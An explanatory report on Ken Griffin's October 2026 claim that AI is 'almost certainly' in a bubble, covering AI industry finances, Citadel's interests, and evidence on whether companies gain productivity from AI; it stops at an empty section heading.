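# Ken Griffin's claim that AI is "almost certainly" in a bubble

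## What did Ken Griffin say about an AI bubble?

Ken Griffin is an American investor who founded and still runs Citadel, one of the world's largest hedge funds. On Tuesday 20 October 2026, he told Bloomberg, the financial news company, that artificial intelligence is "almost certainly" in a bubble. He also said in the interview that American companies have been "very uneven" in getting value from AI models. He was optimistic about the longer run, saying that the companies that survive a bubble go on to lead markets for decades. Within two days, outlets in the United States, China and Croatia had reported his remarks in surprisingly different wordings.

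Griffin founded two firms, Citadel and Citadel Securities, which people often confuse, as Jim Esposito, president of Citadel Securities, told an interviewer at the Hoover Institution. Citadel is a hedge fund that pools money from institutions and wealthy people and trades with it, aiming to profit whether prices rise or fall. It manages $77 billion, according to 赵, in *“对冲基金界乔丹”：AI“几乎肯定”目前处于泡沫之中*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Citadel Securities is a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell shares and bonds and earns the small difference between its buying and selling prices. Griffin is a large Republican donor who has settled in Miami and has broken with President Trump on trade and immigration, according to Tully (2026), in *Ken Griffin wants to reshape Miami*.

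Griffin gave the interview at the Future of Global Markets conference in New York. His own firm, Citadel Securities, runs the conference, as Pringle (2026) noted for Fortune in *Ken Griffin says Trump's plan for America first was always doomed*. The previous year's conference drew more than 300 senior people from asset managers, hedge funds, central banks and sovereign wealth funds, according to Citadel Securities' *Future of Global Markets 2025 Conference* page. Bloomberg journalist Dani Burger asked the questions, though.

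### How money moves through the AI industry

Griffin used many terms without explaining them, and they are easiest to understand by following a single payment. Suppose a law firm wants an AI model to summarize contracts. It buys access from an AI lab, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI that develops the most capable models. The lab charges by the token, a small unit of text that is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. The firm pays for the tokens in both the contract and the summary.

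Running the model takes computing power, and the lab rents much of it from the cloud giants, the large companies that build and rent out data centres (chiefly Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). The cloud giants fill those data centres with AI chips, the processors that train and run the models. Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and the best-known seller is Nvidia. So the law firm's money travels like this:

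customers → AI labs → cloud giants' data centres → chipmakers

The real industry is more complicated. Alphabet sits at two points on the line because it also develops its own models through Google. A customer can also skip the lab by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. The law firm then pays only for the computing.

The arrangement is risky because of its timing. The chipmaker gets its money around when it delivers the chips. The cloud giant earns its outlay back over years of rent, which depends on what the labs can pay, and the labs depend on customers who may decide next spring to use fewer tokens. Investors cover the gap by buying shares or lending money. They are counting on future payments from the law firm, and many firms like it, to repay everyone further along the line.

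A bubble is a period when assets sell for far more than their fundamental value, which is what the income they can reasonably be expected to produce is worth today. That income is discounted because it arrives later and may not arrive at all. The resulting value can depend heavily on one assumption, such as how long an asset will keep earning. In an invented example, a batch of chips earns $10,000 a year after running costs, and that income is discounted at 10 per cent a year. The income is worth about $57,600 today if the chips earn for nine years, but about $43,600 if they earn for six. A buyer who paid $57,600 for chips that earned for only six years would have overpaid by roughly a third. Economists have no agreed threshold for "far more", and nobody can check in the first year how long the chips will earn.

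### The interview

*Ken Griffin详解“AI大跌”*, by 龙, also for Wallstreetcn, is the fullest account of the conversation and prints many of Griffin's answers at length in Chinese. It dates them to 21 October, a day after the event in New York. Griffin's original English appears in the shorter passages that English-language outlets quoted.

Griffin said, after a sharp fall in chip shares, that people in this market are really starting to do their homework. For two years, as 龙 describes the mood, an investor could buy almost any company with a key position in the data-centre boom and be nearly sure of a gain, including Nvidia, memory-chip makers, the cloud giants, and suppliers of small components in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan. Griffin now saw investors going back to basic research on what these businesses will earn. Nohshad Shah, who heads fixed-income sales for Europe, the Middle East and Africa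 at Griffin's firm Citadel Securities, took a similar view. He wrote that the sell-off suggested investors were becoming more demanding about whether heavy AI spending would bring in enough profit.

Griffin then gave three reasons for doubt.

He began with a possible glut of chips. He said GPUs are like airlines, where filling an empty seat costs so little that even a $20 fare makes money, so fares collapse when there are too many seats. If the supply of GPUs ever exceeds demand, he expects the price of computing power to collapse too, as telecoms prices did around 2000 after companies laid optical fibre that nobody ended up using.

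Griffin also questioned how long chips will keep earning money. Owners can still charge very high rents for GPUs that are five or six years old, but he thinks this will probably not hold over the next five or six years. More and more investors therefore worry that they can no longer value a chip's seventh, eighth and ninth years as they did a year earlier.

Finally, Griffin talked about company budgets. He said the shrewdest American companies are working out which tasks are worth the very high price of the best OpenAI and Anthropic models, and which can run on open-source models for very little. Businesses in general, he said, are looking at their bills from the two labs and saying they need to figure out how to make sure the spending improves productivity.

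The doubt about budgets concerns customers, whose spending funds the data centres and chipmakers. The doubts about a glut and ageing chips concern whoever owns the hardware in the data centres. These problems can also reinforce one another. A law firm that moves its routine work to a cheap open-weight model still needs chips, but if it can use a smaller model it needs fewer of them, and a glut comes sooner. Griffin did not say that a glut exists, and his remark about free fall was conditional.

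Griffin's remark about bills is milder than some summaries made it. In 龙's Chinese report, companies look at what they owe and ask how to make sure they get productivity for it. *Jedan od najmoćnijih ljudi s Wall Streeta oglasio se upozorenjem* (Fišić, 2026), in the Croatian daily Jutarnji list, similarly describes companies looking at their bills and asking how to ensure a result. Fairly satisfied customers might ask that too. The question is weaker than a demand for proof that AI pays off, and much weaker than a threat to stop buying. *城堡投资创办人格里芬：AI近乎肯定正处于泡沫之中* (新浪网, 2026), from the Chinese portal Sina, goes further than the other reports here. In it, Griffin says American companies *should* begin to examine their spending, which turns a description into advice.

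Similarly, the trade publication Hedgeweek's *Citadel’s Ken Griffin warns AI is ‘almost certainly’ in a bubble* reports that companies "have struggled" to turn AI investment into measurable productivity gains. But in the sentence it quotes in support, Griffin calls corporate America "very uneven in its ability to extract value from its AI models", which means that some companies are doing well. According to 龙, Griffin also said that the companies that really use AI well are quickly becoming very good at getting the most from each dollar they spend on it.

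Burger then noted that Anthropic might spend another $750 billion on computing over the coming years, according to the Wall Street Journal, while its customers were learning to economise. He asked whether the two were in tension. Griffin said they were, and that Burger had answered the question by asking it. In Griffin's view, the outcome depends on whether Anthropic can make its models a necessity. He said that if the models really help to defeat cancer or another deadly disease, for example, every drug company will buy them at any price. He concluded with roughly these words: "But we don't know the answer now."

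Griffin made his "almost certainly" remark in response to talk of a bubble. TechSpot's *Citadel's Ken Griffin says investors are "almost certainly" in an AI bubble* (2026) quotes him in English as saying, "Any radical transformation of our economy is generally intertwined with a bubble." He recalled the dot-com years of the late 1990s, when investors put money into internet companies with business models that he called fanciful. Most of the excitement ended in a crash. He said the companies that came through it are the "market leaders for decades to come", and added, "I just wish I'd kept my Amazon stock in that moment."

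The rest of the conversation was more about work than markets. Griffin expects AI to eliminate some white-collar jobs that used to be stable and well paid, such as translation. According to 赵, he said the country deeply needs retraining but has so far only discussed it. He granted that the change is hard on people but thinks they will live better in the end, and said that he and Burger would both surely rather live in 2026 than in 1926. At the same conference, Pringle reported, Griffin argued that the United States should bring manufacturing back with robots running the factories, because most Americans do not want factory work.

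Griffin sees AI as both a threat and an opportunity for business owners. "You're seeing your competitive moats be filled in by bulldozers," he said, referring to the advantages that keep rivals away from a company's customers. The same change makes it easier to start a company, so he also foresees a "golden era for entrepreneurs". He was more positive than earlier in the year, when he called AI "garbage" and later said that its abilities had left him "depressed". He did not expect Citadel, his own firm, to lose its advantage. He said Citadel depends on research, and its edge comes from the creativity and analytical skill of its people. Every stock researcher there has had an AI assistant since late 2025, but Griffin warned against handing human judgement over to it.

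### The wording of the bubble remark

None of the English reports quotes Griffin's full sentence about a bubble. They quote only the words "almost certainly" and paraphrase the rest, so they differ on who or what is in the bubble. Hedgeweek says AI is, TechSpot says investors are, and Fišić says the whole world is in the middle of one. The web address of Bloomberg's article, which TechSpot links to, includes the words "ken griffin says ai almost certainly in a bubble right now", and publishers usually base such addresses on a headline.

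According to 龙, whose report gives the sentence in full, Griffin said that at this moment there is almost certainly a *jubu paomo* (局部泡沫), a partial or local bubble. The report reproduces far more of the conversation than any other, which suggests that 龙 worked from the interview itself rather than from Bloomberg's write-up. But no other report describes the bubble as partial. 赵's earlier piece, for the same website on the same morning, says only that AI is "almost certainly" in a bubble. A translator might also have used *jubu* for a loose English phrase such as "a bit of a bubble" or "a bubble in parts of this".

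Bloomberg's wording therefore fits the broad reading better, and the narrow one is based on a single unconfirmed, translated report. Only the recording or a transcript can settle which is right. Citadel Securities did publish a transcript of the previous year's interview, *A Conversation with Ken Griffin* (2025).

If AI as a whole is in a bubble, the cloud giants, chipmakers and labs should all look expensive relative to their expected income. A partial bubble requires only one overpriced segment, and in a boom this large it would be surprising not to find one. That makes the narrower claim much safer but less interesting.

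Griffin was also somewhat cautious elsewhere in the interview. TechSpot quotes him as saying that "these bubbles, if we want to use that word," often coincide with great technological change. He seems to have been more certain that prices had risen too far than that "bubble" was the right word. In the published accounts, he doesn't name an overpriced company, estimate how far prices are too high, or predict when they will fall.

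Griffin was not telling investors to leave the AI trade, according to *对冲基金一哥：AI“几乎肯定”处于泡沫中* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Cailian Press carried by the financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网). If his Amazon story carries any advice, it favors holding, since he regrets having sold. Citadel Securities was not urging investors to sell that autumn either. One of its strategists, Scott Rubner, expected AI shares to recover after the American midterm elections in November.

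The Cailian report adds that his warning was about valuations, not demand for AI. As evidence of strong demand, it cites results from the same Tuesday, including those of the server maker Super Micro, which forecast quarterly revenue of $18.5 billion to $19.5 billion when analysts had expected about $15 billion. The distinction is useful because investors can overpay for companies even when customers badly want their products. But it does not quite fit what Griffin said, since his worry about budgets is about demand, and a glut would mean that demand had failed to keep up with supply.

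### Four separate claims

Griffin's remarks contain at least four claims, which the headlines merged. Each claim needs different evidence, and any one could be true while the others are false.

The bubble claim itself is that investors are paying too much for AI companies. Testing it means comparing those prices with the income the companies can plausibly earn. Neither strong sales nor a bad month for chip shares settles the question.

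The claim that companies now gain unevenly from AI can be checked against surveys, company accounts and productivity figures. It supports the bubble claim less than it seems to. Companies that have not yet learned to use AI may learn, and then today's uneven results would be a reason to expect more income later. They may also give up and cut their spending on it. Griffin's account of the best users is consistent with either outcome.

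Griffin predicts that chip owners will earn less than they have planned for if supply exceeds demand, or if old chips can no longer be rented out at high prices. Cheaper computing power would hurt the cloud giants and anyone who lent against the hardware, but it would help customers and any AI labs that hadn't already signed contracts at the old price.

Griffin's claim that survivors will lead markets for decades is the most hopeful of the four and the hardest to use. He did not say which companies he expects to survive. He could be right even if most people who bought AI shares in 2026 lose money, because a company can lead its market for decades and still have been a poor purchase at its October 2026 price.

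## How has Griffin's view of AI changed, and what does he stand to gain?

In the first half of 2026, Griffin changed his mind about what AI can do. In January he said it looked impressive on the surface but was "garbage" underneath. By May he was describing AI agents, programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, that did weeks of expert research in hours. He changed his mind much less about whether investors will earn their money back soon, which he doubted in October 2025 and again a year later. Reports often merge these two questions, which makes him look more erratic than he has been. He has money at stake in several ways, but no publicly known interest gives him a clear reason to talk AI shares down.

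### What AI can do

Griffin's doubts were about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Citadel has used machine learning, software that learns patterns from data, for about ten years. On 1 July 2024 he told Citadel's new interns in New York that large language models had brought AI to an "inflection point", according to Hetzner (2024), in *Ken Griffin is hitting pause on the AI hype*. But he did not expect them to become more valuable within three years than the people he hires straight from university. He compared them to self-driving cars, which cope with common situations and struggle with rare ones. His audience may have influenced the message a little, since he was hoping to hire the interns.

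In October 2025, Griffin still saw generative AI as useful for productivity but unproven at finding alpha, the extra return that hedge funds try to earn, according to The Deep Dive's *Citadel’s Ken Griffin Recasts AI Risk Inside High Finance*. He made the "garbage" remark on 22 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

Less than four months later, he told an audience at Stanford's business school that AI had become "profoundly more powerful" and that he "went home one Friday, actually fairly depressed", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Billionaire Ken Griffin used to dismiss AI as ‘garbage.’* AI agents at Citadel were doing work in hours or days that once took people with master's degrees and PhDs in finance weeks or months.

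On 2 June, in an interview that Goldman Sachs published as *Citadel's Ken Griffin on AI, US-China Tensions, and US Data Centers* (2026), Griffin explained what had upset him. A colleague had built an AI agent to check the academic finance papers that Citadel's researchers read for trading ideas. A paper might report that companies buying back their own shares later outperform. A researcher rebuilds the analysis to confirm the published result, then tests it on data the paper did not use, because some patterns do not appear in new data. This took a specialist six to eight weeks per paper, but the agent did it in two to three hours on average.

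For someone working a 40-hour week, that is roughly 80 to 160 times faster. But Griffin did not say how often the agent gets a paper wrong, what it costs to run, or whether any idea it found has made money. Rivals can use similar agents to read the same papers, so the advantage may not last. He also chose a striking example. At Stanford he put the gain in software engineering at only 15 to 25 per cent.

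The new system did not lead to job cuts at Citadel. Griffin said he has more problems than people to work on them. By October he was also saying that new technology had sped up trading and left investment teams more time for research, according to 赵.

Griffin did change his mind, but by less than the move from "garbage" to "depressed" suggests. In October 2025 he already said that computers would "absolutely" keep raising productivity in the long run. In 2026 he was surprised by how soon AI could do highly skilled work.

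### When the money comes back

Griffin gave his fullest account of the timing in October 2025, when Bloomberg's Francine Lacqua interviewed him at the previous Future of Global Markets conference. According to Citadel Securities' transcript, he said AI companies would have to deliver "literally trillions of dollars of value", and he saw a real chance that this would take 20 or 30 years instead of three to five. He said the personal computer has been changing the world for 50 years and is still not finished.

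He also expected "a lot of fallout in the AI story over the next couple of years". One of his examples was Lotus 1-2-3, a spreadsheet program that beat its rival VisiCalc and then disappeared within a few years when Excel arrived. Spreadsheets did very well, but investors in Lotus did not benefit. He said fear of missing out was driving the market, and recalled the crash of 1987, when American shares lost almost a quarter of their value in a day without an obvious trigger. His bubble remark a year later was therefore a more confident version of a view he already held.

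He was just as doubtful at Davos. When Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist asked him whether AI was hype, he answered "Of course! Of course!", according to Webull's *Billionaire Ken Griffin of Citadel Dropped a Can't-Miss, 2-Word Reality Check*. He doubted the forecasts at least as much as the technology. IBTimes UK's *Citadel's Ken Griffin Says AI Boom is Fueled by Hype* reports that he called AI increasingly powerful but thought the hype served to justify enormous spending on data centres.

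The Goldman Sachs interview fits this pattern less well. When Goldman's Raj Mahajan asked what the market was mispricing, Griffin talked mostly about oil and war. He called the past year's growth in company earnings "unbelievable" and did not describe AI shares as expensive. He also said that practically all the world's computing power was in use and that its price had risen beyond what people would have projected two or three years earlier. Four months later he was worrying about a glut. These views are consistent, because the glut was only a possibility, but the strength of his doubts about the payoff clearly varied during the year.

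His two views are also in some tension. If agents can already do PhD-level research, AI companies might earn large sums much sooner than 20 or 30 years from now. But a useful technology doesn't always make its sellers rich, because competition can pass the gains on to customers. Griffin was talking about companies in general when he described them losing their competitive advantages, but his point could apply equally to AI labs that sell similar models.

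### What he stands to gain

Griffin and his partners are together the biggest investor in Citadel's funds, so he makes money when the funds do. Citadel's largest known AI deal of 2026 resulted from a fall in share prices.

The seller was Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner founded to invest in AI. The fund borrowed heavily. It returned 439 per cent in the first half of 2026 and at one point managed more than $20 billion, according to 李's Wallstreetcn report *AI“神童”折戟华尔街* (2026). Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* (2026) describes how AI shares then fell in July and the banks that had lent to the fund put pressure on it. Citadel bought about $16 billion of shares from the fund in a deal that took less than 24 hours.

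The purchase paid off quickly. Citadel's flagship fund rose 5.9 per cent in July, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book*, though the deal came in the last days of the month and the fund had many other investments. By late August, Citadel had shed more than 80 per cent of the risk it had taken on, according to a letter to investors cited in Opalesque's *Citadel sold 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio, gathering huge profits* (2026). The letter listed nearly 100 block trades (single sales of large parcels of shares) totalling over $4 billion. That is about a quarter of the original $16 billion, so Citadel probably removed the rest of the risk through smaller sales or hedges. In November, Risk.net named Citadel its *Hedge fund of the year* (2026) and noted that it had unwound the positions at a profit.

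So by October, Citadel probably had much less to lose from a public warning about AI shares than in early August. Its purchase also shows that it can make money when overstretched AI investors have to sell quickly. That doesn't mean Griffin wanted another fall, and any shares Citadel still held gave him a reason to want prices to rise.

Citadel's stock market filings give mixed evidence about which way it is betting on AI. Large investment managers in the United States must list their holdings of American-listed shares after each quarter, in a filing called a 13F. In the third quarter of 2026, Citadel cut its holdings of Apple, Amazon and Nvidia by $2.4 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Ken Griffin's Citadel Sells $2.4B of Apple, Amazon, and NVIDIA Shares* (2026). The article suggests that worries about AI spending may have prompted the Amazon and Apple sales. But Citadel also raised its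 stake in Microsoft by 55 per cent and bought more of Meta, and both companies are spending enormous sums on AI.

A 13F is a poor guide to a hedge fund's overall bet because it leaves out short positions, in which a fund sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back for less. Suppose a fund owns $1 billion of Nvidia shares and has shorted $1.5 billion of other chipmakers. Overall it is betting against chipmakers, but its 13F lists only the $1 billion. A 13F also lists options, which give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price, at the value of the shares they cover. A fund that paid $5 million for options on $100 million of shares would list them at $100 million, whether it was betting that the shares would rise or fall.

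The filings also go out of date. The trading firm Jane Street held 23.8 million Nvidia shares on 30 September, twice as many as three months earlier, as Chittum (2026) reported in *Jane Street more than doubled its Nvidia stake last quarter, filings reveal*. By the time the public learned this in November, Nvidia's share price had dropped nearly 13 per cent in five days, and the filing did not show whether Jane Street had lost money. Citadel's filing likewise describes its position three weeks before Griffin's interview, and may include shares left over from Situational Awareness.

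It is unclear whether Citadel or Citadel Securities owns part of any AI lab. A 13F wouldn't have shown a stake in Anthropic, because the company was still private on 30 September. Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Anticipate Anthropic IPO* names Coatue and D1 Capital as Anthropic investors. *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Jane Street bought Anthropic shares in 2024 from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX. Situational Awareness had a stake worth about $5 billion, but Citadel's deal did not include it. The fund sold that stake in a parallel process at a 20 per cent discount, according to *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* (Dina, 2026). If Citadel owns part of a lab, Griffin's warning went against his own interest.

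Citadel Securities is a market maker, so it can profit from busy trading in both a boom and a crash, although a sudden price jump can hurt it if it is holding the wrong shares.

Griffin's firms are also customers of the AI industry. He told Goldman that large market makers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing power, so the price collapse he described in October would cut Citadel Securities' costs. It might also help smaller rivals, since he said businesses with low margins cannot afford today's prices. But one television interview is very unlikely to cause a chip glut.

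### How much weight his word deserves

Griffin is most credible on Citadel's own use of AI. He sees the work first-hand, and he gave specific figures that contradicted what he had said in public a few months earlier. He does have reasons to make the firm sound impressive, since his audience at Goldman's event included investors who might give it money. But if he had only wanted to advertise the firm, he probably wouldn't have called AI "garbage" earlier.

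Griffin's view of prices is a forecast. Citadel is the most profitable hedge fund since its inception, according to LCH Investments figures that Webull cites, so he is clearly good at making money in markets, but predicting a crash takes different skills. When Goldman's audience asked him about hedging, he said he works out how much the worst case would cost and whether Citadel could survive it, which doesn't require knowing when it will happen.

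Griffin's record on AI shares is mixed. The fallout he predicted in October 2025 reached Situational Awareness within a year. But that fund had returned 439 per cent in the six months before its fall, so an investor who sold every AI share after hearing him could have missed large gains. He also reversed a very confident judgement about the technology in under four months, which is a good reason to treat his "almost certainly" as less than near-certainty.

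Griffin's evidence about other companies is second-hand and fairly weak. He has told much the same story since 2024, when he said at the Milken Institute's conference that executives asked how they use AI give enthusiastic answers "that have almost nothing to do with AI", as Hetzner reported. At the same conference in 2026, he said he had asked chief executives how AI was transforming their businesses and got "six or seven extraordinary stories". A few weeks later, he told Goldman that he had asked the same question at a dinner and heard four or five stories of real productivity gains, of which "not one involved AI".

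Griffin placed that dinner "about two years ago", before companies had agents like the one that alarmed him, so the story is poor evidence about how companies were using AI in October 2026. The story also depends on an unusually narrow definition of AI. He credited the gains to machine learning, optimization and digitization, and he seems to reserve "AI" for something closer to agents, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Ken Griffin says everyone is misinterpreting the AI revolution*. Most researchers count machine learning as a branch of AI, so some of his dinner guests may have been right.

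Griffin has better sources than dinner conversation. He told Goldman that he has access to card-spending data from millions of Americans, which helps Citadel estimate quarterly sales at Starbucks or McDonald's. But this data cannot show whether an AI model made anyone at those companies more productive.

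## Are companies getting more productive with AI?

Some companies are clearly getting more productive with AI, but most cannot yet show it. In experiments, AI usually helps people with single tasks, though the size of the gain varies widely. In a survey of 6,000 firms, the great majority saw no effect on their productivity, meaning the output they get from their workers and equipment. American productivity has grown faster since 2023, but economists can trace little of that growth to AI. So "very uneven" is a fair description, and this evidence supports it much better than Griffin's dinner conversations do. The main weakness of the evidence is that most of the studies of workers and companies used data from before the spring of 2026, when Griffin changed his own mind because of AI agents.

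### Gains on single tasks

The best-known experiment found that AI slowed software developers down. METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do, ran it from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, breaking large projects into pieces of an hour or two. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When allowed AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that were about two years old by December 2026.

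Dubach (2026) recounts on a personal blog a study in which developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI, yet believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well, ran from 2 to 39 per cent longer. The result is a poor guide to current models, but the developers' mistake still matters because many newer studies ask people how much AI helps them.

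METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers than the first. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February but warned that they were unreliable. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, according to Dubach, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, so a slowdown remained possible in both groups.

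The trial probably understated the gains, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had kept certain tasks out of the trial. Suppose AI would halve the time a developer needs for three tasks out of ten and make no difference to the rest. If the developer keeps those three out, the trial will show no gain. METR also had trouble timing people who ran several agents at once. The developers' reluctance is only weak evidence that the tools had become useful, since those in the first trial also thought AI was helping them.

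Gains varied even within this small group. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated an overall speedup of 6 per cent. The speedup was 12 per cent on tasks where the developers had predicted a large benefit, and 25 per cent for the developer who gained most. The developers could therefore tell to some extent where AI would help, even if they misjudged by how much. METR's data were roughly a year old by December 2026.

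A more recent survey produced far larger numbers. METR (2026) asked technical workers how AI tools had changed their work, and the median answer was that they worked three times as fast. They estimated that the *value* of their work had risen less, by a factor of 1.4 to 2 depending on the question. That gap makes sense if people use AI partly for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. When METR asked the same question about different dates, respondents said AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027.

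METR doubts that the gains are this large. Its staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers' estimates had been in 2025. Respondents also recalled a gain in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown among different people. The upward trend in the reported gains is more believable than their size.

Programmers are unusual workers, so experiments on other people matter too. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a business problem similar to those people meet at work. They paid participants for doing well and gave only some of them an AI assistant. AI improved performance on average, and people with less education gained substantially more, which narrowed the gap between education groups. But education still affected the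 results of a further exercise that everyone did without AI, so the assistant had not narrowed the gap in what people could do alone.

Skill in using AI may matter more than education. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which people similar to early-career office workers taught themselves a technical subject, either with a language model or with traditional materials. The model helped on average. The ability to get useful answers from the model, discard bad ones and check the rest predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who were good at this gained a lot, while those who were bad at it gained little or did worse than without AI.

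A company that buys the same AI subscription for two teams could therefore see a large gain in one and a loss in the other. But both experiments gave people set exercises rather than following them through months of their own work. The participants also used older models than those of December 2026, by at least four months in Cruces and colleagues' experiment (published in August) and at least seven in Anand and Idan's (published in May).

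Trials inside real companies are more realistic but can take years to publish. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) analyses a four-week trial at the Chinese internet company Alibaba in January and February 2024. Alibaba took 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year in the job and randomly chose some of them to get an AI assistant. Together, the 5,940 agents handled about 2.56 million chats during the trial. Alibaba launched the assistant for all its agents the day after the trial ended, so it probably made that decision before anyone could study the results in depth. The paper came out in March 2026, and by December the technology it covers was almost three years old.

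### What companies report

Effects on whole companies are much harder to find. Fortune (2026) reported in February that nearly 90 per cent of firms in a survey had seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Storm, a harsh critic of the AI industry, gives a figure of around 80 per cent for what appears to be the same survey, and says it covered 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia that actively use generative AI.

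The two figures may measure different things. If 90 per cent of firms saw no effect on jobs and 90 per cent saw none on productivity, the share that saw no effect on either could be as low as 80 per cent. By either figure, most companies had noticed no change.

That doesn't show that AI did nothing for the majority. If AI makes the 50 programmers at a 1,000-person company 30 per cent more productive, the whole company gains about 1.5 per cent, which executives could easily miss among ordinary changes in sales and staffing. The survey also covered the previous three years, and for most of that time companies had chatbots rather than capable agents.

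Executives in the survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or a little under half a per cent a year. Economists would consider that a large gain, though it is tiny for an investor who hopes AI will transform every business. American output per hour grew by only about 1.5 per cent a year between 2005 and 2022.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, and did most of their analysis in June. They found that AI use was growing fast, but most firms used it lightly or not at all. The average productivity gain across all firms would therefore be small even if AI worked very well wherever people used it seriously.

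Companies talk to investors about AI more than these results would suggest. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *AI and Productivity* (July 2026) examined earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors and analysts. Executives increasingly mentioned AI when they discussed productivity improvements, even though its effects were not clear in national data. They have good reason to boast on these calls, so these mentions are weak evidence of real gains.

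Goldman Sachs looked at company results from the last quarter of 2025 and found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*. But it found gains of about 30 per cent in two specific uses. Those large gains fit Griffin's wording better than they fit the claim that AI has failed.

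The most pessimistic figure comes from a 2025 report by Challapally and colleagues at MIT, which many people cite as proof that 95 per cent of company AI projects fail. Storm describes the finding as zero return on 95 per cent of generative AI pilots, the small trials that companies run before adopting a tool. The report is based on interviews, surveys and a review of 300 AI projects that companies had made public.

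This evidence can't support such a precise failure rate. The report says in one place that 95 per cent of businesses got no return, and in another that only 5 per cent of custom-built AI tools reach regular use. These are different claims, since a company could drop nine tools, keep the tenth and make money overall. Dropping a pilot can also be sensible, because companies run pilots to find out cheaply what doesn't work.

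Companies also used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, which more than 80 per cent of organizations in the report had explored or piloted and about 40 per cent had deployed. If an employee saves an hour a day with a chatbot, that time doesn't count towards the success of a custom project. The report is useful evidence that many companies struggled to build their own AI tools in 2025, but it did not measure the return on AI in general. Its data were also well over a year old by December 2026.

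### Why faster work may not reach the accounts

According to Fortune, MIT researchers claimed in 2023 that AI could raise a worker's performance by nearly 40 per cent. Company accounts show no gain close to that, partly because most jobs involve many tasks and AI may speed up only some of them.

In software, for example, writing code takes up about 25 to 35 per cent of the work, according to Dubach, and the rest includes planning, testing and review. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 30 are coding. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the project takes 85 hours, and the team can produce about 18 per cent more in the same time. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 70 hours, and the team could produce about 43 per cent more.

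Griffin's own estimate for software engineering at Citadel, 15 to 25 per cent, is close to the result of this calculation for a doubling of coding speed, though the match may be a coincidence. The calculation also assumes that AI helps only with coding, which is becoming less true now that agents can test and review code. But faster coding can create more code for people to check, so the other 70 hours may grow.

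In most kinds of work, checking AI output takes time. Suppose a lawyer needs two hours to summarize a contract and an AI model needs one minute. If the lawyer then spends 90 minutes comparing the summary with the contract, the firm saves less than half an hour. The lawyer could save more time by checking less, but one missed clause might cost the firm more than the saved time is worth. Anand and Idan's results suggest that people differ a lot in how well they check AI output.

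A company can also lose the gain if it doesn't change the rest of its process. If the finished summary waits three days for a partner's signature, the client doesn't get it any sooner. The lawyer may spend the saved time on other clients, which benefits the firm, or have an easier week, which is good for the lawyer but doesn't show up in the firm's accounts.

Finally, customers may get the benefit. A law firm that bills by the hour earns less when a job takes less time, unless it raises its rates or finds more work. If its rivals use the same AI models, competition will probably lower the prices clients pay. In October 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found "zero financial payoff" from AI outside the big technology companies, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*. This finding is more recent and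 more worrying than most of the surveys, but a company can become more productive without becoming more profitable.

Which of these explanations is right matters to the AI labs. A law firm that has passed its savings on to clients still needs AI to keep its prices down, so it will probably go on paying for it. But a firm whose lawyers spend all the saved time checking the AI's output has good reason to cancel.

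### What successful companies do differently

In the MIT report, companies that worked with an outside partner succeeded about twice as often as those that built their own AI tools. Budgets favoured visible functions such as sales, although the report found better returns in back-office work. Large companies started the most pilots but were slow to extend them to the whole business. Only two of the eight sectors in the report showed much change in how they operate.

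These comparisons are between companies that chose for themselves whether to buy or build, so they don't prove what caused the success. A company with a common, simple problem can probably buy a finished product, while one with an unusual problem has to build its own and is more likely to fail. Buying instead might not help the second company.

Anand and Idan's experiment gives firmer evidence on one point, because they controlled which participants received conceptual maps showing how the ideas in a subject fit together. Results varied less from person to person among those who received the maps. They concluded that standard ways of working can reduce the inequality AI creates between skilled and unskilled users. A company might get a similar effect by giving all its staff one tested procedure for a task instead of letting each person experiment.

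The agent that Citadel uses to check academic papers has a similar advantage, since researchers can compare its results with published ones. Many office tasks have no such test. It is hard to tell whether AI has improved a strategy memo, for example, and a company that cannot tell will struggle to learn which uses of AI to expand.

### What the national figures show

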